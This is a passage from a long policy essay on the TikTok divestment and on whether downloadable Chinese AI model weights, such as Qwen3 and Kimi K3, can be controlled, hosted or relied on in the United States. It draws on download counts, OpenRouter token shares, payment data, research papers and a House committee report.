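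Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, eventually to January 2026, far beyond the single 90-day extension in the law. The Justice Department wrote to Apple that the company had incurred no liability, and permanently gave up claims against it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others received letters too. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes the legal position behind the letters as a radical theory under which presidents could nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers. The postponements are also hard to reconcile with the security threat the government had described in court, because they let TikTok operate as usual for another year.

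### Who controls TikTok now

The sale closed in January 2026. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app's data, security and content moderation. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX own 15% each. According to TechInformed, which cites a company memo, new investors hold 50% in total, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit. ByteDance and its earlier backers together hold half of the venture, though some of those backers are American. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) points out that ByteDance is also the largest single shareholder.

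The venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, describes a seven-member board, which has an American majority and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. TikTok's global business still handles US e-commerce, advertising and marketing, so ByteDance runs much of the side of TikTok that makes money.

ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that this arrangement puts the venture at legal risk because of the ban on cooperation over the algorithm. Two investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March, and a former TikTok employee sought to join them. Their *Tan v. Trump* motion to amend (2026) alleges that ByteDance can still take data from American users and push propaganda to them. The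 investors and the former employee have an interest in the outcome, and the government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case.

In May, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law, asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would go on supplying and overseeing it (Markey, 2026). With a single copy, the venture could in principle inspect the code and then develop it alone. If ByteDance kept sending updates, each one would need checking, and Markey described how ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to choose between leaving users exposed and installing code that nobody had properly reviewed. Oracle once estimated that reviewing TikTok's code, about two billion lines, would take three years.

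In July 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. It reasoned that ByteDance's 19.9% stake in the venture did not give it control, and that ByteDance had not "developed" the new version of the app because the venture was retraining the algorithm. The office relied on facts in a letter from the venture's own general counsel and conceded that different facts could call its conclusion into question. The White House budget office lifted the device ban in August (Vought, 2026, in *Rescission of M-23-13*). If retraining is enough to change who developed software, an American startup that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen3 has a good claim to have developed the resulting model.

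### Applying the remedy to a downloaded file

Washington could act against TikTok because TikTok had an American business to sell, needed app stores and hosting firms that the government could fine, and ran on servers that someone else could take over. But if an insurer in Ohio runs Alibaba's Qwen3 on a server in Virginia, forcing Alibaba into a sale would achieve little, because the insurer's copy would work the same way whoever owned the original.

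Many developers download weights from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts model files, and many run them on American clouds. The government could threaten these firms as it threatened Apple, which would stop most newcomers and anyone who relies on a cloud company to run the model. But an insurer that already had the weights on its own machines could keep using them. The TikTok app is also a downloaded file, but it is useless without TikTok's servers, whereas a language model's weights can be run without its developer's servers. To cover existing copies, a ban would have to forbid each organisation to use them, as some American rules on Chinese models do for government bodies.

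The insurer already has an American operator. American servers, an American host and no data going back to the Chinese owner are roughly what the US government spent more than five years trying to get from TikTok. A downloaded model can run that way from the first day, so the data argument, the only one the Supreme Court accepted, has little force against it. The worry about hidden manipulation remains, because training affects a model wherever it runs, and weights are even harder to inspect than TikTok's two billion lines of code.

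This applies only to the file of model weights. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also has a chatbot app that sends users' questions to servers in China. The app has an owner and an operator and is distributed through app stores, so the remedy used for TikTok, a forced sale or a ban, would suit it well.

Beijing also has less control over AI models that people can download. The 2020 catalogue gave China a say over TikTok because only ByteDance had the algorithm when the rule changed. Alibaba has already released Qwen3 for anyone to download, and China cannot use export licences to recall those copies, though it could still stop Alibaba from publishing its next model.

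## The argument that downloadable weights will integrate AI

Nobody can delete the copies of Qwen3 that already sit on other people's computers. From facts like this, many people conclude that AI models will divide China and the United States less than search and social media did. The conclusion needs more support than that one fact can give it. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

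1. Anyone can copy published weights cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. Whoever holds the weights can run them without the developer.
3. Users gain little from choosing the model that other people use, so they choose by price and quality.
4. Developers will keep publishing the strongest models.
5. Governments will allow people to use them.
6. Users will trust them.

If all six are true, people in both countries can choose from the same models, and many will use one from the other country. The argument applies only to the models themselves, so it gives no reason to expect Americans and Chinese to share a chatbot, let alone a social network.

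Premises 1 to 3 concern how files and markets work, and there is already good evidence on them. The other three depend on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best work, what officials in Washington and Beijing forbid, and whether an American bank is comfortable using a Chinese model. Premise 4 is stronger than the argument needs. Most corporate AI work does not require the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, so companies would still have a reason to use published models that were good and cheap but not the best.

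### Copying a very large file

Kimi K3 is a hard test for premise 1 because it is so big. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched it in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a broad index of model performance, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

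K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored in 4 bits each, instead of the 16 bits often used. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, could download that in a little over three hours.

The actual file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that Moonshot kept some parts of the model, such as the component that reads images, at higher precision. The larger size adds about 20 minutes to the download. One of the most capable AI models in the world therefore fits on a single 2-terabyte drive and can be downloaded in an afternoon.

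Moonshot would find it hard to recall the model. A third party has already uploaded a complete copy of its 118 files to Hugging Face. If Moonshot deleted the original, that copy would stay up until Hugging Face removed it, and no one could recall private copies. Moonshot's licence also has no clause for withdrawing permission from people who follow its conditions.

In 2026 the White House cut off foreign access to Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, and later restored it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu, said the episode had pushed many countries towards open-weight models, because once they have the weights "no one can take it away from them." He was speaking at an event that Gardels describes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*.

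So Premise 1 is true, but a stored copy of K3, like the Ohio insurer's copy of Qwen3, will fall behind as newer models come out.

### Who can run what

Storing a model is much easier than using it. To produce each token, a computer needs the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips, because reading them from an ordinary drive would take far too long. Nvidia's B200, a common data-centre chip, has 192 gigabytes of this memory. K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights would just fit on eight B200s, which hold 1,536 gigabytes in total, but running the model also takes some memory.

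The real file is 1,560 gigabytes, too large for eight B200s. The chips also need memory for data on each conversation they are handling. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used free program for running models, puts the minimum at 16 B200s and says K3 "can barely fit" in one machine with eight B300s, a newer chip with more memory.

Older chips can also run K3, in larger numbers. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computers, ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100s, at $64 an hour, the day after Moonshot published the weights. The model was answering eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack has a product to sell, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* supports its result, describing an outside user successfully running the model on half as many chips of a later type. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for regular service, according to SemiAnalysis.

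At $64 an hour, running K3 around the clock costs about $560,000 a year, and whether that is worth paying depends on how busy the chips are. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so $64 buys about 4.3 million tokens. To match that price on rented chips, a company would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens every second, day and night. By Taboga's figures, Moonshot's service writes about 33 tokens a second per answer, so the company would need about 36 answers in progress at all times. The true break-even point is somewhat lower because Moonshot also charges for input. Few companies have demand that steady, but a host with thousands of customers in different time zones easily can.

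Smaller open-weight models can run on an ordinary laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, comes in a version with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and downloads in about half a minute on the same connection. Ng told the same audience that anyone could download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop. That is true of models this size but not of K3, which has 350 times as many parameters. The small model can summarise a letter or pull names out of a contract, but it can't do the long programming jobs that made K3 famous.

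Premise 2 is therefore true, but mainly for organisations. A person with a laptop can run a small model. A university, bank or government can run K3 if it has a reason, such as secrecy, to pay for idle chips, but everyone else who wants K3 needs a host.

None of these operators needs Moonshot. vLLM supported K3 on the day the weights came out, on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The vLLM team had previewed its work a week earlier, which suggests that Moonshot shared details in advance. But outsiders then improved the system without waiting for Moonshot. Inferact, a company that works with vLLM, trained a small extra model that guesses several tokens ahead so that K3 only has to check them. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Moonshot had also published a fast program for one of K3's unusual components. An independent programmer rewrote it to run better on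 H100s, and the vLLM team tested and adopted the changes within a day.

Taboga recounts that after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for a time because it had too few chips to serve everyone. When the maker of a closed model runs short of capacity, would-be customers have to wait or buy something else, but K3's could go to another host once Moonshot released the weights.

### Hosts as a point of control

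Most people who use a large open-weight model will use it through a host. In the United States, the hosts include the three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell access to Chinese models on their own servers, as Quartz reported in 2026. Amazon promises in its marketing that it does not share customers' data with the model's developer. Customers deal only with an American company, often one they already pay.

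The same arrangement makes Chinese models easier to block. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do business with the federal government, so the kind of pressure that the TikTok law put on app stores could cut off a large share of K3's American users within days, though it would not reach private copies.

Moonshot AI has some control over hosts too. K3's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, but a company that sells access to it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. That limit counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, so it applies to every large cloud provider. The July 2025 licence for K2, the previous generation, had no such rule and only required very successful products to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

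A big host therefore needs permission from Beijing-based Moonshot, and Moonshot needs to stay on good terms with the Chinese government. If Chinese officials wanted to keep K3 off American clouds, they might not need an export rule, because they could press Moonshot not to sign a license. The file would still run on an unlicensed host's servers, so Moonshot would have to sue, probably in the host's own country, to enforce the license requirement. A small host might risk a lawsuit, but Microsoft would not.

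Most of this does not apply to companies that use K3 internally. An Ohio insurer that ran K3 on its own computers to help its staff would need no agreement, whatever its size. If it built K3 into a customer product that earned more than $20 million a month, it would have to show the name "Kimi K3" on screen, which some American customers might dislike.

So hosts restore some of the control that is lost under premise 2, but their control is weaker than Facebook's over its network. A customer who loses one host can send the same requests to another, possibly in another country, and get the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports rapid growth in the number of companies that host models and attributes it to open-source entrants.

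### Does it matter which model other people use?

Premise 3 is about network effects, which kept Chinese users on Chinese platforms long after the Great Firewall first put them there. In social media the effect is direct, because anyone who leaves a platform without their friends loses contact with them there.

In search the effect is weaker and works through data. A search engine learns from what its users click, so the popular one gets better at answering rare questions. Habit and default settings account for the rest of its advantage. In August 2024 a US federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. A large part of the case concerned its payments to be the default on phones and browsers, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

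Open-weight models have no direct network effect. The insurer's copy of Qwen3 would answer just as well if no one else used the model. There is still an indirect effect, because a popular model attracts people who publish adapted versions, write guides and fix problems, which helps later users. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open release speeds up both the worldwide adoption of Chinese models and Chinese labs' improvements on one another's work. That could give an early leader a lasting advantage. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), which applies the economics of network effects to language models, warns that markets can settle on an inferior technology this way, but suggests that rapid progress in AI keeps any one firm from a stable lead.

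Much of the work of building around one model carries over to another. The vLLM program runs K3, Qwen and many American models, and lets other software call all of them in the format that OpenAI designed for its own API. Moonshot's paid service accepts both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. Software written for an American closed model can therefore often be switched to a Chinese open one by changing a web address and a model name. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a blog essay, claims that users can also keep the same prompts. That is a bit optimistic, since models respond differently to the same instructions and a careful company will test everything again. But a company can do that work alone, whereas people leaving a social network have to persuade their friends to move too.

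The evidence is weaker for the second half of the premise, that users choose by price and quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability. If buyers cared only about price and test scores, few would pay for closed models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace OpenRouter, found that, across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

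The near-flat line comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more, so it may mostly show that people will pay for quality, which premise 3 allows. As Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs*, measuring how buyers respond to price requires seeing the price of the same model change. Fradkin's own evidence is more favorable to the premise. Four popular apps on OpenRouter used several models at once, apparently because different models suited different jobs. An app that already uses several models can add or drop a Chinese one without much trouble.

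All of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, describes them as developers who want the option of leaving, and notes that the data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts. Enterprises that have already tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly. Ordinary users of a company's own chatbot hardly choose a model at all, because the company changes the default for everyone when a new version comes out. The premise is only half true for these users, who may not care what other people use but choose only the service, not the model behind it.

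### Memory, agents and integrations

The best objection to premise 3 is that even if models have no network effects, the companies that sell them are building products that are harder to leave than the models themselves. Chatbots remember their users' jobs, families and tastes. Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, log in to email and company databases. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that using an assistant more gives it more context, which improves its answers and leads the user to share still more, until switching feels like "a cognitive amputation."

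There is some evidence that knowing the user is valuable. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used votes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing models. The baseline gave everyone the model with the highest average rating. Choosing the model that the average person would prefer for each question beat the baseline 54% of the time. Also accounting for the individual's tastes raised this to 65%. Most of the gain came from knowing the person, and a service that has talked to someone for two years is well placed to know them.

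But memory is fairly easy to move. In March 2026 Google introduced tools that bring preferences and chat history from other AI apps into its Gemini assistant (Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes the launch in Arab countries). Anthropic took a simpler approach, writing a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a list of what it remembers, which they then paste into Claude. The newsletter Engineer's Codex concluded that the time needed to switch was "measurable in minutes." A list of facts may not include everything an assistant has learned about a user, and a company could make exports worse if it started losing customers. Still, moving memory is easier than moving a social network, because a person who switches from WhatsApp to WeChat can't transfer their friends.

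Switching providers in the middle of a job costs more than switching between jobs. When a conversation gets long, the provider can keep a processed version of it, called a cache, and charge much less for reading it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending identical conversations to a DeepSeek service that had them cached and a Qwen service that did not. Switching to the new provider cost about 13 times as much as staying with 10,000 tokens of history, and about 26 times as much with 200,000. The difference came from losing the cache discount, since the new provider charged 44 to 47% less than the old one would have charged to read the same history from scratch. The customer loses that discount once per conversation, so an agent six hours into a programming task has good reason to finish with the model it started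 with, but it can use any provider for the next task.

Business integrations probably keep customers from switching longest. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, makes it easier to change models, while login systems, stored memory and databases that the provider hosts make it harder. AI may also remove some of this lock-in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI can do the work of moving, so that only information that cannot be exported, or business partners who refuse to move, would still hold a customer.

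Investors seem to believe that the products around a model protect a company better than the model does. Taboga compared share prices from 15 to 17 July 2026, around K3's launch. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell AI models, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong models but have large businesses in shopping, cloud computing and messaging, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga warns that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, affected markets on those days. That news can hardly explain why Zhipu fell so much more than Tencent.

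If lock-in does return, it would tie customers to whoever runs the service, which may not be the company that trained the model. An American company that has built its work around Microsoft's cloud is stuck with Microsoft, which can offer it Chinese models today and remove them next year. This kind of lock-in could leave the model layer quite integrated, but it would let a few large companies decide which models to offer, and those are the companies governments find easiest to pressure.

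Consumers are in a worse position because their service and model usually come from one company. If Americans settle on ChatGPT and Chinese users on a Chinese assistant, and each assistant builds up years of memory about its users, consumer AI will separate much as search did. App stores and default settings could reinforce that separation. The judge in the Google search case was worried enough about the influence of distribution that the remedies of September 2025 also barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app.

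### More like Linux than Facebook, up to a point

Open-source software is a better comparison for open weights than Facebook is. Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together, runs on servers all over China and the United States. Taboga finds that the spread of free software in the 1990s enlarged the market and moved profits to support, infrastructure and customer relationships rather than eliminating them. American companies that host Chinese models and sell access to them fit this pattern.

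Political disputes have affected Linux without splitting it. In October 2024, its leaders removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of official maintainers to comply with sanctions, but people in Russia can still use the software.

An open-weight model is closer to a free finished product than to a shared project like Linux, because outsiders cannot easily make the next version. Any good programmer can read and repair Linux's code, and continue developing it if the original developers stop. With K3's weights, a programmer can fine-tune the model, compress it or speed it up, as Inferact did, but cannot use them to make a K4 cheaply. Moonshot keeps its training data private, and a training run at that scale takes an enormous number of chips.

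Android, the phone operating system that Google leads, shows that code can be open while the useful services that go with it are not. Anyone may use Android's basic code for free, but phone makers need a licence from Google to include its app store, maps and Gmail, or the background services that many apps rely on for logins and notifications.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that American companies may not supply without government permission. Google stopped licensing its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code, and the Mate 30, which it launched that September, ran well on it. Losing Google's services did Huawei little harm in China, where they had been missing from phones for years and Chinese app stores had replaced them. By mid-2020 Huawei had more than 40%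 of the Chinese market. In Europe, phones without Google apps were hard to sell. Huawei's sales there shrank while Xiaomi, another Chinese company that still had Google's licence, grew quickly. American limits on Huawei's access to chips, which tightened in 2020, also account for part of the fall.

Huawei then began to leave Android. It announced its own system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in 2021, at first keeping much of Android's code so that people could still use their apps. The version released in October 2024 dropped that code and no longer ran Android apps, so Chinese developers had to write new ones. Huawei could still use Android's open code after the cut-off, but five years later it had a separate system.

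For AI, the weights correspond to Android's free code, and the services around them, such as hosting, memory and connections to other software, correspond to Google's services. How much a country loses in a cut-off depends on who supplies those services. An American company using Qwen3 on an American cloud is in the position of Huawei's customers in China, who already had local services and hardly noticed the loss of Google. A company that relied on Moonshot's own hosted service would be more like Huawei's customers in Europe. Huawei's response to its cut-off is a problem for the integration argument. It had a working copy of Android that nobody could take away, but it spent years and a great deal of money replacing it because it no longer wanted to depend on an American company for anything.

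### Who expects integration and who expects a split

Ng, whose view is often counted on the side of integration, was complaining about American policy. Ng expects many countries to adopt Chinese open models, and Americans to use them too, but would prefer the models to be American. Ng also worries that more and more companies will build software on a Chinese supply chain.

Viola Zhou was more positive in a May 2026 article for the news site Rest of World, headlined "What AI race? China and U.S. AI worlds are tightly connected". Zhou emphasizes research networks, collaboration and a shared culture more than downloadable weights. PulseAugur's *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, a machine-written summary of the article, adds that Chinese and American researchers exchange papers over WeChat, and that influence runs in both directions, with DeepSeek and Qwen now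 shaping work in American labs. Such ties could survive if every lab stopped publishing weights, but they could weaken, even with weights still available, if researchers found it harder to travel or to work for foreign companies.

In *The Great Divide*, Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) at the Boston Consulting Group argue that the United States and China are each building a full set of AI technologies to depend less on the other. They argue that the two sets are becoming incompatible and that company heads elsewhere may soon have to choose a side. This applies Huawei's 2019 reasoning to whole countries. The argument seems premature as a description of models in 2026. On the day its weights came out, K3 ran on American chips in free software that anyone can use, and it answered requests in a format from OpenAI. The argument is much more plausible as a forecast about chips and clouds.

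Others think the important divide is between open and closed AI rather than between the two countries. Brookings, the Washington think tank, has described the contest as open innovation against closed control. Axios reported a similar split between cheap open models, mostly Chinese, and expensive closed ones, mostly American, though American companies such as Nvidia also release open models. This description is probably more useful to buyers. But it gives less reason to hope for integration, because open models and Chinese models are now so nearly the same group that a rule against one would also affect the other.

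In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that either country can complete a separate stack soon. They rate each layer of the technology, with China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and the two sides equal in models. Models are thus the layer where each side could most easily do without the other, and for now they are also among the easiest things for either side to get from the other.

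## How much American firms and researchers use Chinese models

American companies can use Chinese models without paying or telling anyone, so nobody knows exactly how many do. Researchers instead measure downloads, traffic through a marketplace, payments and published papers. Their figures for 2026 range from about 6% to more than 70%, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

### Downloads and derivatives

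Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, which keeps a public count of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models there. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. The Chinese total had been 97 million a year earlier, and it passed the American total in the summer of 2025.

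A download here means any request for a model's files, including automated ones. Software teams often run automatic tests that fetch a small model every time somebody changes the code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests keep downloading an old model with 125 million parameters that hardly anyone uses for real work. This traffic raises the download counts of companies that publish many small models, such as Alibaba. Six small versions of its Qwen3 had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

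Download counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one to the total.

Comparing models of similar size removes some of the distortion. The table gives the most downloaded Chinese and American model in each size class, using Lambert and Brand's lifetime totals as of 23 May 2026.

| Parameters | Top Chinese model | Downloads | Top American model | Downloads |
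|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0M | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5M |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8M | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6M |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8M | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4M |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6M | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3M |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3M | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6M |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4.4M | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8M |
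| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8M | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6M |

The most downloaded model is Chinese in the smallest size class, by a wide margin, and in the largest, by a narrow one. An American model leads in the four classes between. Some of the American leaders are Llama models that have been accumulating downloads since 2024. But gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, came out four months after Qwen3, and its larger version has more than eight times the downloads of its closest Chinese rival. Mid-sized models fit on one machine and are good enough for a lot of office work, so their downloads are probably a better guide to business use than those of a model with 600 million parameters.

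Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the automatic traffic by counting one download per user per day, dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads, and ignoring any download of a model more than a year old. For August 2024 to August 2025 they put China's share of downloads at 17.1% and America's at 15.8%. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups, many of whom repackage other people's work. The largest of these publishers, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads. A Qwen model that such a group has repackaged does not count toward China's share.

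The near tie is consistent with Lambert and Brand, who also had the two countries almost level in August 2025. China built its big lead in the months since then, which only the raw counts cover. A congressional report in November 2026 put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That is well below the 56% implied by Lambert and Brand's totals, perhaps because the committees included kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out.

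Derivatives are better evidence of real use, because making one requires someone to choose a base model and spend time and computing power modifying it. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives that name their base model and have more than five downloads, excluding copies that had only been repackaged. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 69%. Llama's share fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026.

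None of these counts is specific to Americans. A download in Jakarta adds as much to Qwen's total as one in New York, so the totals show which models developers worldwide prefer, and American use has to be inferred.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

In early 2025, US companies sent under 10% of their tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from dozens of developers, to Chinese models and about 80% to American ones. From February 2026 the Chinese share was above 30% every week, and Forkast, a news site, reported a peak of 46%. In July, Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reported a higher record of about 58%, three times the mid-January level. That figure is probably an average over several weeks, since the share reached 63% in the first week of July.

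These are shares of all the tokens that US companies bought on the site, from both open and closed models. People often confuse them with shares of open-model use, which are much higher. In January 2026, Chinese models had 72.7% of tokens worldwide among the most popular open models on OpenRouter, by Lambert and Brand's count, but roughly 19% of all the tokens that US companies sent through the site. The larger figure excludes closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it isn't China's share of all AI use.

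OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative because they are unusually willing to switch models. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) acknowledges that the site's traffic also leaves out the big cloud providers, consumer apps and companies that run models themselves.

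OpenRouter's marketplace is also fairly small. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, so OpenRouter's total for the year equals about ten weeks of Google's traffic at that rate.

Most of the token traffic comes from agents, which send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's, and 99% of the tokens in agent traffic were input. By November agents accounted for 79% of all tokens but only 21% of requests. A developer who moves one busy agent to a cheap Chinese model can therefore shift more tokens than thousands of people typing questions.

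One model can also account for much of the total. In the week to 22 November, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Six of the site's nine most used models that week were Chinese, and together they processed 111 trillion tokens, nearly six times the 19 trillion processed by the other three, which were American. That comparison leaves out the roughly 80 trillion tokens that went to models outside the top nine.

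Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost roughly ten times as much on average. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic alone had about 12% of the tokens and about half of the spending. Chinese models probably received most of the money spent on open models, but that would still put their share of total spending at no more than about a quarter.

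Neither token counts nor spending measures how much useful work a model does. Token counts overstate the importance of agents that repeatedly reread their own notes, and spending overstates the importance of the companies that charge the most. But customers keep paying ten times more for the closed model when they could buy the cheaper one on the same site, presumably because they think they get something extra for the money.

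### Payments

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills, can see what its customers buy. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses in its data that bought AI were paying for a platform that serves models, which is how most companies would use an open-weight model they did not want to host.

Ramp's 6.1% figure counts firms equally, whether they spend $50 or $5 million a month. The platforms also sell American open models, so some of these firms may never use a Chinese one. More importantly, the figure leaves out use that produces no separate bill. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines pays only for the machines, and one that rents Kimi K3 from Amazon gets a single bill from Amazon. The figure is best read as the share of firms that deliberately sought out open models, and it excludes an unknown number of others that use them.

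Forkast also reported that DeepSeek had reached the top of Ramp's list of trending software vendors. Such a list favors fast growth, which is easiest from a small base, but it shows that some American businesses were paying DeepSeek directly rather than through an American host.

### Models in research papers

Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers provide a record that companies do not. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software then removed papers that only mentioned a model or whose authors had used one only for help with writing, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

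Dunivin separated papers that use a single family of models from those that use several. Researchers who need a model as a tool, such as a psychologist classifying interview answers, usually pick one, so the single-family papers help show which models they choose. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT models accounted for 44.2% of these papers, down from 80.9% in 2023. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 22.0%, Llama for 8.6% and DeepSeek for 3.0%. Papers that use several families are mostly about AI itself, and 62.1% of them included Qwen, almost as many as included GPT (64.6%).

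Much of the growth comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that authors with a Chinese institution chose a Chinese open-weight model in 37.1% of single-family papers in 2026. The share was 15.4% for authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China, and 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023, for papers with no visible link to China. Papers in this last group were twice as likely (18.5%) to use an open-weight model from outside China.

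The 9.2% is the closest figure for American scientists, though it also covers all other scientists without a link to China. It may be too low. Dunivin could establish an author's country for 82.1% of the papers that used closed models but for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, so Qwen papers were much more likely to drop out of the comparison. Publication also takes months, so a paper that appeared in June 2026 may describe experiments from 2025. Even so, this group now uses a Chinese model in about one paper in eleven, up from almost none three years earlier.

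### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, which wanted to find risks and began asking American firms about their use of Chinese AI in April 2026. Their joint report of 20 November covers the home-rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and want to keep the models out of federal contract work. But the usage figures come from the companies, which had no reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese AI to a hostile committee.

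Airbnb runs customised versions of the Chinese model Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese companies. It was making approved, "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, meaning at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. That threshold is low, since $5,000 pays for a little over three days of running Kimi K3 at the $64 an hour that Hyperstack charged. DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

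The six months have received most of the attention, which serves the committees' interests. The rest of DoorDash's answer matters at least as much, because a firm that can replace most of its Chinese models immediately does not depend on them much. DoorDash also had an interest in telling Congress this, but its account fits the earlier evidence that software written for one model usually works with another.

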